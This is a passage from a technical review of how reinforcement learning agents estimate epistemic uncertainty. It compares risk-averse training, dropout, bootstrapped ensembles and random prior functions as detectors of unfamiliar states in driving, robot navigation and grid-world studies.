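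Pessimism also needs enough data to produce caution, and it can reduce accuracy on familiar inputs. In an experiment with noisy rewards and only 1 per cent of the digit images, greater pessimism did not produce caution, because the networks had not learned that asking for help gives a constant reward. With 10 per cent of the images, the caution was stronger than with the full set. But 1-of-20 then answered only 89 per cent of familiar digits correctly when it worked on them one at a time, compared with 99 per cent for 10-of-10, according to the 2021 version of the paper.

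### Aversion to chance at a blind intersection

A policy can also be cautious without estimating epistemic uncertainty. In their 2021 study, Hoel and colleagues simulated a 12-metre truck approaching an intersection where it must give way to crossing cars, some hidden from view. Every second, the agent driving the truck chooses to stop, hold its speed or go. It gains 10 points for getting across and loses 10 for a collision or near miss.

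The agent learns the distribution of returns for each action, in the form of quantiles. If $Z_\tau$ is the return at quantile $\tau$, then a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes are no better than $Z_\tau$. An ordinary agent maximises the average over all quantiles. A risk-averse one maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U(0,\alpha)}[Z_\tau]$$

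Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average. Hoel and colleagues tested several values of $\alpha$ in sparse traffic, with a new car every ten seconds on average, and in dense traffic, with one every two seconds.

| Traffic | $\alpha$ | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
| Sparse | 0.5 | 0.1% | 24.0 s |
| Dense | 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Dense | 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
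| Dense | 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |

In sparse traffic, the ordinary agent drove through at full speed if it saw no cars. The risk-averse agent slowed down so that it could still stop if one appeared.

A rough calculation, which ignores near misses, shows why the two agents behave differently. The fast truck's average return, counted from the moment it would finish, is 0.892 × 10 − 0.108 × 10 = 7.84. The slow truck collects its 10 points 8.2 seconds later. With the study's discount factor of 0.95 per second, those points are worth 6.57, so the ordinary agent prefers to drive fast. In the worst half of outcomes, collisions account for 10.8 of the 50 percentage points, so the fast truck's average falls to 5.68. The slow truck's average hardly changes, so driving slowly becomes the better choice.

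Hoel and colleagues generated the test episodes in the same way as the training episodes, so nothing in this comparison was novel. The risk-averse agent also didn't need a better estimate of the danger. In one example with a hidden car, both agents' learned distributions gave a negative return a probability below 10 per cent, but the risk-averse agent put more weight on that possibility.

A truck that approaches blind intersections slowly would probably also have more time to stop for a kind of road user absent from its training. An observer might think the truck had recognised something new, but it approaches every blind intersection this way. This caution gives no protection when the learned distribution wrongly contains only good outcomes. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that rewards in their digit task involve no chance, so a policy averse only to chance has no reason to ask for help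 when shown a boot. They also cite a 2022 study by Ying and colleagues, which they read as showing that optimising CVaR in a single training environment produced little extra caution when conditions changed.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Sometimes the caution comes from the way a network extrapolates. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images or texts became less like the training data, network outputs often moved towards a fixed value. This value was usually close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best single answer for a network that has to ignore its input:

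$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct outputs for the $N$ training examples, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. With squared error, the best constant is the average of the training outputs. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions.

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a weight matrix and adds a fixed term, the bias. Training tunes the matrices to a small set of directions in which familiar features vary. Unfamiliar features lie partly outside those directions, so the matrices pass on less of their signal. As the signal weakens from layer to layer, the biases increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that if the signal at a late layer were zero, a network's output would be close to the optimal constant.

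Whether the constant prediction leads to a safe action depends on what the network learned to predict. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 point for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a wrong answer and got 0 for abstaining. Picking one of the ten classes without using the image is right a tenth of the time, for an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is better. A network trained to predict rewards did abstain more often as the researchers added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier learns only which class is correct. Its constant prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, and abstaining isn't one of the classes, so it kept guessing and lost more points as the noise increased.

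The single network in the digit task also predicted rewards, and its constant prediction was also safe, because each digit action is right about a tenth of the time and so earns 0.1 on average, less than the 0.25 for asking for help. Yet the network hardly ever asked for help when shown clothing. The size of the rewards may explain part of this. Suppose a network starts with a confident prediction of 1 for one class and drifts in a straight line towards the constant. In the experiment with abstaining, the prediction falls below 0 after 22 per cent of the distance from 1 to −3.5. In the digit task, it falls below 0.25 only after 83 per cent of the distance from 1 to 0.1. A moderate drift would therefore be enough to make the network abstain in the first experiment, but not to make it ask for help in the digit task.

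For a collision predictor, the constant would be the share of collisions in its training data. If a controller like the MIT robot's received this probability for all 11 movements, with equal variances, the movements would differ only in their time to the goal, and the robot would take the fastest route. If all the members of an ensemble drifted to the same constant on unfamiliar inputs, they would also agree more, and the ensemble's variance would fall. These effects may not occur in the MIT robot, because its networks receive only a short list of measurements, while Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

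The drift has exceptions even for images. When the researchers altered digits to fool the network, its outputs moved away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age. It predicted higher ages for noisier photographs, perhaps because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. Blurred photographs did produce the drift. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur, and they left reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning for future work.

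### A driving agent with information about hidden cars

In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) gave an agent information about errors in its perception, whereas the methods described so far compute uncertainty from the agent's own networks. The agent drives in a simulator behind cars that brake periodically, and has to cover 150 metres of straight road as fast as possible without a collision. It controls only the accelerator and brake, and sees the road as a simplified map from above.

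The researchers made this map unreliable by hiding the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind or all the other cars. One agent trained with these errors and received no warning of them. Another received four extra inputs that identified the kind of error, or were all zero if the map was correct.

The agent without information about uncertainty drove defensively. A stretch that looked empty on its map could contain a car, and it couldn't tell when, so training favoured caution in general. The agent with this information adapted to the situation, driving less cautiously when its perception was reliable. It usually finished faster while still taking the risks into account.

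This case favours the informed agent, because its signal is always correct and identifies the missing cars, which no ordinary uncertainty estimate would do. Both agents had also encountered every kind of error in training, so the uninformed agent's defensive driving was a learned response to familiar errors and needed no uncertainty estimate.

### Removing the uncertainty term

Cautious behaviour in an unfamiliar scenario is therefore weak evidence that a policy detected anything. To find out whether the uncertainty estimate is responsible, researchers can remove it from the decision rule and repeat the same encounters. They need to do this in familiar scenarios too, as these invented distances between a robot and a pedestrian illustrate:

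| Closest distance | Familiar pedestrian | Unfamiliar pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| With variance penalty | 1.2 m | 1.6 m |
| Without variance penalty | 1.0 m | 1.4 m |

The robot keeps 0.4 metres further from the unfamiliar pedestrian with or without the penalty, which adds the same 0.2 metres for both pedestrians. The additional 0.4 metres is therefore not evidence of recognition and must come from something else, such as the predicted collision probability. If the robot without the penalty had passed both pedestrians at 1.0 metre, the penalty would have added 0.6 metres for the unfamiliar one and 0.2 for the familiar one, which would be evidence that the estimate responded to the change.

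Researchers can also replace each movement's variance with its average from familiar episodes. This keeps most of the general caution the penalty creates and removes only the penalty's response to the current situation.

The digit experiments allow a similar comparison between the 10-of-10 and 1-of-20 policies. Both use the same networks, but 10-of-10 averages out their disagreement and asks for help less often. The risk-averse truck has no epistemic term to remove, and its caution comes from the value of $\alpha$. Setting the informed driving agent's additional inputs to zero would not remove the information, because zeros mean that every car is visible. Grabowsky and colleagues made the fair comparison, with an agent trained without those inputs.

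Lütjens and colleagues had a version of their controller without the variance penalty, but they reported no such comparison for uncooperative pedestrians.

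## A test of dropout against ensembles as detectors of unfamiliar states

The MIT robot's variance combined dropout with disagreement between five networks, so either could explain why it did not rise around uncooperative pedestrians. Sedlmeier and colleagues at LMU Munich tested the two estimators separately on agents that learned the same task. Ensembles detected unfamiliar states far better than dropout did. The mathematics of a single layer shows how dropout can miss them, although a later comparison with another learning algorithm produced a much less clear ranking.

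### A grid with start and goal swapped

The 2019 experiment used a grid of 12 by 4 squares, with a wall between the left and right halves. The agent started each episode on a random square on the left and had to reach a random goal on the right. It lost 1 point for every step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. The network received three maps, showing the agent, the goal and the walls, and predicted the value of a move in each of the four directions. For the test, the researchers swapped the two sides. No goal had appeared in the left half during training, so both the network's input and the route were new.

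The test compared four estimators. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout kept each unit on with 95 per cent probability and ran 10 passes. Concrete dropout also ran 10 passes but learned a separate dropout rate for each layer. The bootstrap network had 10 output layers, or "heads", on top of shared hidden layers, and each head trained on a random sample of about a fifth of the data. The fourth estimator added a random prior function to these heads.

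The uncertainty estimate should have fallen over 10,000 episodes in the training grid, but it did so reliably only with the two bootstrap methods. With dropout, it sometimes rose. The bootstrap estimates were also higher in the swapped grid throughout training, and the prior widened the gap. With dropout, estimates were higher in the swapped grid early in training but lower later. An alarm based on dropout could therefore have worked early in training but failed once the agent had improved.

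### Unfamiliar by degrees

In their 2020 study, Sedlmeier and colleagues changed the environment in steps. During training, the agent started in columns 0 to 4 and the goal was in columns 7 to 11. Each new configuration moved the starting range one column to the right and the goal range one to the left. In a second task, the agent had to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad that was in the upper left during training, and the researchers moved the pad towards the lower right in five steps. The agents received less reward as the changes grew.

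The detector flagged a state as unfamiliar if its uncertainty exceeded the training average by more than one standard deviation. The researchers scored the detector with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged states that are unfamiliar) and recall (the share of unfamiliar states that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Estimator | F1 on the grid | F1 on the landing task |
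|---|---|---|
| Concrete dropout, 40 or 80 passes | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |
| Bootstrap, with or without priors | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |

If a test contains equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar states, a detector that flags everything scores 0.667. On that assumption, dropout did worse than such a detector on the landing task, and its lowest score on the grid means that it caught only about one in a hundred unfamiliar states. The bootstrap scores rose as the environment changed more, but the dropout scores showed no such pattern. The dropout uncertainty estimate fell sharply between the second and third grid configurations, even though the agent's return also fell.

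The lowest bootstrap score, 0.674, is barely better than flagging everything, but it comes from the smallest change. In that configuration, four of the five start columns and four of the five goal columns also occur in training, so 64 per cent of episodes begin with a combination of columns the agent could have met before. The scoring still counts all of those states as unfamiliar. By the fifth configuration, none of the start or goal columns overlap with those in training, and the bootstrap scores 0.958.

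Differences in architecture and training loss also weaken the comparison. The dropout networks predicted both a mean and a spread for each value, while the bootstrap networks had ten separate heads. Sedlmeier and colleagues, following a 2018 study of image classification, suggest that dropout does worse because it reduces a network's capacity and its passes are less diverse than an ensemble's members. A more basic reason may be the source of the spread.

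### What the spread between passes depends on

Consider a layer that adds up its inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$. Dropout keeps each input with probability $q$ and divides the inputs it keeps by $q$, so that the average output stays the same:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i \frac{z_i}{q}, \qquad z_i = 1 \text{ with probability } q, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The variance of $z_i$ is $q(1-q)$, so the variance of $z_i/q$ is $(1-q)/q$. The inputs drop out independently, which means their variances add:

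$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, gives an equivalent result for the weights of a linear model. Its formula for the variance contains the weights, the input and the keep probability, but not the number of training examples that resembled the input, so training data can affect the variance only by changing the weights.

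Suppose such a layer predicts the gap, in metres, between a robot and a pedestrian. The first input is 1 whenever a pedestrian is close. The second is +1 if the pedestrian turns aside and −1 if they walk straight on. In all 100 training examples, the pedestrian turned aside and the gap was 2.25 metres. With $q = 0.8$, training with squared error gives each input a weight of 1. The layer then predicts a gap of 2 metres rather than 2.25, because larger weights would increase the dropout noise.

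For comparison, Bayesian inference gives the exact epistemic variance of a linear model. If the observation noise and the prior for each weight both have a variance of 1, the epistemic variance at input $x$ is $x^{\top}(X^{\top}X + I)^{-1}x$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix.

| Pedestrian | Input | Predicted gap with dropout | Dropout variance | Exact Bayesian variance |
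|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns aside (familiar) | (1, 1) | 2 m | 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 2/201 ≈ 0.01 |
| Walks on (unfamiliar) | (1, −1) | 0 m | 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 2 |

The two pedestrians differ only in the sign of the second input, and squaring removes the sign. Dropout therefore gives them the same variance, while the exact calculation gives the unfamiliar one a variance about 200 times as large.

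In a small ensemble without dropout, the networks' predictions would differ for the unfamiliar pedestrian. The training data fix only the sum of the two weights, at 2.25, and how each network divides that sum depends on its random starting weights. One network might end with weights of 1.5 and 0.75 and another with 0.5 and 1.75. Both predict a gap of 2.25 metres for the familiar pedestrian, but they predict 0.75 and −1.25 metres for the unfamiliar one. A negative gap is physically impossible, but the disagreement is still a useful warning.

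The formula also implies that doubling every input quadruples the dropout variance. Random noise raises the average of $x_i^2$, so a noisy observation increases the variance whether or not the network trained on noise. This effect may have contributed to the MIT robot's higher variance with noisy observations. If missing values became zeros, the effect can't explain the large rise when the robot lost the pedestrian's position, because zeros reduce the variance of a linear layer. That rise must then have come from the networks' non-linear parts or from their disagreement.

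Deep networks are more flexible than this example. Their hidden units can respond to unfamiliar inputs in ways that make the later layers vary more. Dropout sometimes detects novelty for this reason, but training does not require the units to respond this way.

### More data need not narrow the spread

The exact Bayesian variance for the familiar pedestrian falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 with 10,000 training examples instead of 100, while the dropout variance stays at 0.5.

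Ian Osband made this criticism in a 2016 workshop paper subtitled "Bayes, Bootstrap and the Dangers of Dropout". *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) corrected an error in the derivation and kept the conclusion. Osband and his coauthors prove that copying every example in a data set any number of times leaves the distribution of dropout outputs unchanged, because training minimises an average loss and the copies don't change the average. They call this result "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of exact copies, but they also trained a small network on growing amounts of data for a simple regression task. The spread of its outputs did not narrow with dropout, but behaved much more sensibly with bootstrapping.

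Their simplest case is a linear network with $d$ units that estimates the average of some quantity. If $\mu$ is its mean prediction, the standard deviation between passes is

$$\sigma = \mu\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{dq}}$$

The spread is thus proportional to the prediction. With 64 units and $q = 0.95$, it is 0.29 for a prediction of 10 and 2.6 for a prediction of 90. At the start of training, the predictions of an agent in the grid world do not yet reflect the 100 points the goal is worth, so they have to grow as it learns. If its network behaved at all like this one, the dropout spread would have grown too, even as the agent became more competent. States in the swapped grid with low predicted values would have had a low spread. This would explain both the rising estimates and the reversal, but Sedlmeier and colleagues did not check for it.

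Osband and colleagues were mainly concerned with exploration. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines by running one dropout pass and playing the machine with the higher prediction. Even after thousands of rounds, some passes will still give the worse machine the higher prediction, so the agent never stops losing money on it. In a novelty alarm, the spread on familiar states stays high, and designers have to set the threshold above it.

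### What learning the dropout rate can repair

Supporters of the Bayesian interpretation have a reply, which is that the dropout rate should not be fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a problem. A network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore let training adjust the rate through a loss that has, in simplified form, these parts:

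$$\text{loss} = \text{average prediction error} + \frac{1}{N}\Big(\text{weight penalty} - K\,H(q)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $K$ is the number of units the layer can drop, and $H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is largest at $q = 0.5$. Prediction error favours little dropout, while the last term favours heavy dropout, though the last term's influence shrinks as $N$ grows. To make the rate adjustable by ordinary gradient methods, the researchers replaced the on–off switch with a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name.

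The method becomes less uncertain with more data, as intended. On points scattered around a straight line, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. In a reinforcement learning task, an agent balanced a pendulum on a moving cart using a learned model of their motion. The model's uncertainty declined over the episodes, and the agent matched the reward of an earlier version with a fixed dropout rate of 0.1.

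In both experiments, however, Gal and colleagues measured uncertainty on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. They showed, contrary to Osband's criticism, that uncertainty falls where there are data, but they did not test whether it stays high elsewhere.

Learning the dropout rate may not help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, because the factor $(1-q)/q$ in the variance formula is the same for every input to a layer. Changing the rate therefore scales the variance of both kinds of input together. If learning raised $q$ from 0.8 to 0.98 in the pedestrian example, the weights would settle at about 1.11 and both variances would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. *Deep Insights* derives that, for linear models, the best keep probability approaches 1 with unlimited data. The variance would then vanish even for the pedestrian who walks on, a case the data never included.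 A deep network with a different rate in each layer may not scale all variances so evenly, but each learned rate still applies to all inputs alike.

Choosing the dropout rate is also harder in practice than in theory. Gal's thesis describes "mixed results" from optimising it. In one experiment, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the Bayesian objective than no dropout, although the network without dropout predicted the test data better.

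Sedlmeier and colleagues expected concrete dropout to solve the problem on the grid because its dropout rate adapts to the data, but it did not. All the dropout scores from their 2020 study come from this version. Osband and colleagues describe a further difficulty for agents that learn values, as Sedlmeier's do. Such an agent trains its value for one state partly on its own prediction for the next. If state 1 always leads to state 2 without a reward, then, ignoring discounting, the two states have the same value and should be equally uncertain. But if the agent fits an independent estimate for state 1 to samples from state 2 by squared error, the best fit is the average of those samples, with no uncertainty, even when the uncertainty for state 2 is exactly right. The pendulum experiment avoids this difficulty because its network predicted movements rather than values.

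### Actor-critic agents

The grid and the landing task are small, and both use Q-learning, in which the agent learns a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Many robots in simulation instead learn with actor-critic algorithms, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the return. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tested several estimators with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular actor-critic algorithm.

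They used four simulated bodies that learn to move and four Atari games. For the bodies, they produced unfamiliar states by changing gravity, friction or the size of body parts. For the games, they took scenes that human players had recorded in advanced levels the agents had never reached. Because these are valid game scenes, they resemble the uncooperative pedestrians more closely than images corrupted with noise would.

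The comparison included dropout with four passes, ensembles of four networks, and Masksembles, a 2021 method that switches off units in a few fixed, overlapping patterns, so that the resulting sub-networks share some weights. Bykovets and colleagues measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar state receives a higher uncertainty estimate than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the critic's uncertainty and the reward of the dropout and ensemble agents as a percentage of an ordinary PPO agent's reward.

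| Task | Dropout | Ensemble | Masksembles | Reward, dropout | Reward, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 66% | 23% |
| Ant | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 48% | 19% |
| Walker2d | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 22% | 4% |
| Swimmer | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 44% | 15% |
| Seaquest | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 88% | 3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 90% | 9% |
| Berzerk | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 96% | 44% |
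| Space Invaders | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 82% | 31% |

Dropout was the best method for Ms. Pac-Man but worse than guessing for three of the four moving bodies. Four passes give a noisy estimate, but noise only pulls the score towards 0.5. A score of 0.31 means that unfamiliar states usually had a smaller spread than familiar ones. This could happen if the spread grows with the predicted return, as in Osband's linear network, and a body with altered physics ends up in positions from which the critic predicts little reward. Familiar states can also have unusually high uncertainty. Bykovets and colleagues noticed that the critic's uncertainty estimates for Ant rose at the start of each episode, when the body is still in the air and the choice of action hardly matters.

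The ensembles did well on the grid but not here. Their average score is 0.61, the same as dropout's, while Masksembles averages 0.77. But the ensemble agents had barely learned their tasks. PPO is designed for a policy to learn from its own recent actions, but the four networks shared their experience, so each trained largely on the others' actions. The researchers think this stopped the networks from learning properly. They attribute the ensemble's 0.97 on Walker2d to a collapsed policy whose familiar states barely varied, which made any other state easy to detect. These results are therefore a poor guide to what a well-trained ensemble would detect, and the researchers note that ensembles have worked better with Q-learning.

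Most of the settings in this comparison suited the ordinary agent. Bykovets and colleagues also ran a separate search on the moving bodies, trying 190 settings for each method and task. This time they created unfamiliar states by adding strong noise to the observations. Some dropout agents then earned good rewards and detected the noise well, although fewer did so than with Masksembles. Ensembles could detect the noise well but still learned poor policies. The researchers consider noisy observations easier to detect than changed physics.

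Network size may also matter. *Deep Insights* recommends networks with many parameters because they can fit the data in more ways, and so should be less certain far from it. But *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found in experiments with image classifiers that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in very large networks, sometimes even with little training data. This happened with both ensembles and dropout. The bootstrap networks that did well on the grid were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

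## Ensembles with random priors at a road intersection

Sedlmeier and colleagues measured how well ensembles detect unfamiliar states, but not whether detection prevents accidents. Hoel and colleagues tested this in their 2021 study, at the intersection where risk-averse training had made a truck approach more slowly. The agent, this time not risk-averse, consisted of ten networks, each with its own random prior function. Disagreement among the networks served as an alarm, which prevented almost all collisions when crossing cars drove faster than in training. But this success depends on two settings, and tests in ordinary traffic give little indication of whether those settings are right.

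### Faster cars than in training

During training, the crossing cars had desired speeds between 10 and 15 m/s. They did not react to the truck, so its mistakes led to more collisions than if the cars had braked. In each training episode, one of the ten networks, picked at random, chose the truck's actions. Each experience had a 50 per cent chance of entering each network's own memory.

For the test, Hoel and colleagues raised the cars' maximum speed in stages from 15 to 25 m/s. The truck started close to the intersection at 7 m/s, with a clear view of the crossing road so that hidden cars would not add aleatoric uncertainty. A backup policy took over if the variance of the networks' values for the chosen action reached the threshold. It stopped the truck if braking at 3 m/s² would do so before the intersection, which takes about 8 metres from 7 m/s. Otherwise, it followed the agent's own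 choice, because stopping in the middle of the intersection could cause more collisions.

Without the threshold, collisions increased significantly as the cars got faster. With a strict enough threshold, collisions fell to almost zero, partly because the truck more often failed to cross before the episode timed out at 100 seconds.

In one example, a car approached from the east at 23 m/s. Without the threshold, the truck pulled out and the two collided, but with it the truck avoided the collision. At 15 m/s, the highest speed in training, a car 60 metres away arrives in 4 seconds. At 23 m/s it arrives in only 2.6 seconds, so a gap that was long enough in training can be too short.

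This test is easier than the one with uncooperative pedestrians because the networks receive each car's speed as an input, and 23 m/s is unfamiliar as soon as the car comes into view.

### Collisions that remained

An earlier study of a different intersection was less successful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained ten networks with random priors on traffic with desired speeds between 8 and 12 m/s. They measured uncertainty as the ratio of standard deviation to mean, as in the highway study. In familiar episodes this ratio averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99 per cent of cases, so they set the threshold at 0.2.

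The threshold removed every collision in the familiar test episodes. When the researchers gave all the other cars the same speed and raised it as far as 20 m/s, the threshold removed most collisions but not all. They don't analyse the rest, but one of their successful examples suggests that timing may matter. With a car approaching at 20 m/s, the ratio passed the threshold only as the agent's vehicle neared the point where it had to brake, and if it had passed slightly later, the vehicle could not have stopped in time. The vehicle starts each episode at 10 m/s. At that speed, the fallback's strongest braking stops it in 5 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in half a second.

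The ratio can also rise because the mean value falls, even if the networks disagree no more than before. With a standard deviation of 0.032 and a mean of 0.8, the ratio is 0.04. If the mean falls to 0.16 because the situation has become dangerous, the ratio rises to 0.2. Low expected returns, rather than novelty, may therefore have caused some of the alarms. The 2021 study avoided this problem by using the variance alone.

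In the highway study from 2020, one unfamiliar situation raised the ratio only slightly above the threshold. The ratio was usually about 0.01, and the threshold was 0.02. Oncoming traffic, which the agent had never met, pushed the ratio above 0.2. But when a car came up from behind at 55 m/s, 20 m/s faster than any desired speed in training, the ratio for changing lanes was only a little over 0.025. This was enough to keep the truck in its lane, where it braked gently, an action with a ratio of about 0.015, and changed lanes once the car had passed. An agent without an uncertainty estimate changed lanes at once and caused a collision. With a threshold of 0.03, the ensemble might have done the same, although it would still have detected the oncoming traffic easily.

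Hoel and colleagues also placed a stopped vehicle on the highway, 300 metres ahead of the truck. The ratio passed the threshold as soon as the vehicle came within sensor range, at 200 metres. At 25 m/s, the truck needs 78 metres to stop under hard braking, so it had plenty of room. These highway tests cover only individual situations and don't give a collision rate for unfamiliar traffic in general.

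### What keeps the networks apart

Each network in these ensembles has a trained part $f_k$ and a fixed part $p_k$, the random prior function. Its output is

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior. Training changes only $f_k$, but it compares the whole sum with the training target. On the training data, $f_k$ therefore has to learn the target minus $\beta p_k$, which cancels the prior. After enough training, the networks agree there. Elsewhere nothing forces $f_k$ to cancel the prior, and whatever remains of it keeps the networks apart.

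The same mechanism can make the alarm useful in familiar traffic. Hoel and colleagues point out that rare events contribute few training updates, so $f_k$ may not yet have adapted to the prior in those situations. In one of their familiar test episodes, the estimate rose well before a collision, and when the threshold was applied, the vehicle braked in time to avoid it.

Osband and colleagues introduced random priors to improve exploration. Without them, the members of an ensemble that has never received a reward may all learn to predict zero everywhere, and so agree even about states they have never visited. With random priors, at least some members are likely to predict something else there. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that a version of the method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, whose predictions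 away from the data depend on how both $f_k$ and $p_k$ generalise.

### When the cancellation carries over

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the only input is the speed of a crossing car, and training included only the speeds 10 and 15 m/s. The correct values for "go" were 8 at 10 m/s and 6 at 15 m/s. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $f_k$ be a straight line. Its value at 25 m/s then follows from its values at the two training speeds:

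$$f_k(25) = 3f_k(15) - 2f_k(10)$$

At the training speeds, $f_k(10) = 8 - \beta p_k(10)$ and $f_k(15) = 6 - \beta p_k(15)$. Substituting these gives the network's output for the fast car:

$$Q_k(25) = 2 + \beta\,[\,p_k(25) - 3p_k(15) + 2p_k(10)\,]$$

The bracket is the distance at 25 m/s between the prior and the straight line through its values at 10 and 15 m/s. The table compares three networks whose priors bend after 15 m/s with three whose priors continue in a straight line. All prior values include the factor $\beta$.

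| Network | Prior at 10 and 15 m/s | $f_k$ at 25 m/s | Bent prior at 25 m/s | Output | Straight prior at 25 m/s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | −2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3, 1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| C | −2, 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With bent priors, the outputs are 5, 0 and 1, and their variance is 4.67. One of the thresholds in the 2021 study was a standard deviation of 2, or a variance of 4, so this variance would trigger the alarm. With straight priors, all three networks output 2 and the variance is zero. If pulling out in front of the fast car leads to a collision, the correct value is close to −10, and all three networks overestimate it by about 12 points despite the zero variance.

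The straight priors themselves differ at 25 m/s, with values of 4, −3 and 4, so random differences between priors are not enough to produce disagreement. The differences also have to take a form that $f_k$ doesn't carry over from the training data.

Real networks are more flexible than straight lines, but they could fail in a similar way. In the driving studies, $f_k$ and $p_k$ have the same architecture, so $f_k$ could cancel the prior for every input by becoming a copy of $p_k$ with the right scale and the opposite sign. Training doesn't usually find exactly this solution, since it also has to fit the returns, but it could find something close to it over a limited range. The networks use rectified linear units, so their outputs are piecewise linear. Just outside the training data, $f_k$ and $p_k$ may each continue the linear piece they were on, and the cancellation would then continue too.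 This might be one reason the car at 55 m/s raised the estimate so much less than oncoming traffic did.

In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2023) replaces random priors with networks designed to make the initial values as diverse as possible, and reports better results on control and exploration tasks. More diverse priors should make the networks less likely to agree by accident. In the example with straight priors, however, the outputs would still be identical no matter how much the slopes differed.

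### The prior's strength and the number of networks

The 2021 study varied both $\beta$ and the number of networks, $K$. This is how the agents performed in traffic like that of their training, without the alarm:

| Setting | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$, $K = 10$ | 3.0% | 29.4 s |
| $\beta = 100$, $K = 10$ | 2.8% | 32.1 s |
| $\beta = 300$, $K = 10$ | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| $\beta = 1000$, $K = 10$ | 1.8% | 44.6 s |
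| $\beta = 300$, $K = 3$ | 3.0% | 34.8 s |
| $\beta = 300$, $K = 30$ | 1.9% | 34.6 s |

Hoel and colleagues conclude that the two settings, $\beta$ and $K$, have little influence on ordinary performance. This fits the collision rates, which stay between 1.5 and 3.0 per cent, better than it fits the crossing times. But when they tested the same settings with faster cars and the alarm switched on, the agent detected dangerous situations well only if both $\beta$ and $K$ were large enough.

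A designer who saw only the results for familiar traffic might reasonably choose $\beta = 0$. It gives the shortest crossing time and fewer collisions than a single ordinary network, whose collision rate was 4.0 per cent. The table does not show that this choice removes the priors and makes the uncertainty estimate a weaker warning of novel situations.

In the example with three networks, the outputs at 10 and 15 m/s are 8 and 6 for any $\beta$, because $f_k$ cancels a prior of any strength. At 25 m/s, halving $\beta$ halves each network's distance from 2. The variance with bent priors then falls from 4.67 to 1.17, below the threshold of 4, so the ensemble fails to flag the fast car. With straight priors, it fails to flag the car at any $\beta$.

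A very strong prior is hard for $f_k$ to cancel even on the training data, so raising $\beta$ as far as possible doesn't solve the problem. There is also no standard value. The researchers used 50 on the highway, 1 at the first intersection and 300 at the second. They advise scaling $\beta$ with the size of the rewards, but the rewards for crossing and colliding were only ten times larger at the second intersection than at the first. They chose the values by informal search because a systematic search would have taken too much computation.

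The number of networks matters because a small ensemble measures variance poorly. Suppose the outputs of all the networks that training could produce follow a bell curve with a variance of 6, and the threshold is 4. An ensemble of three would miss the situation 63 per cent of the time because its members' outputs happened to be too close together. This falls to 33 per cent with 10 networks and 11 per cent with 30.

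Osband and colleagues found that the benefit of larger ensembles levelled off fairly early in their exploration tasks. This may not apply to alarms, because an agent needs only one network that predicts a high value in a new state to explore it, whereas an alarm depends on the spread of the whole ensemble.

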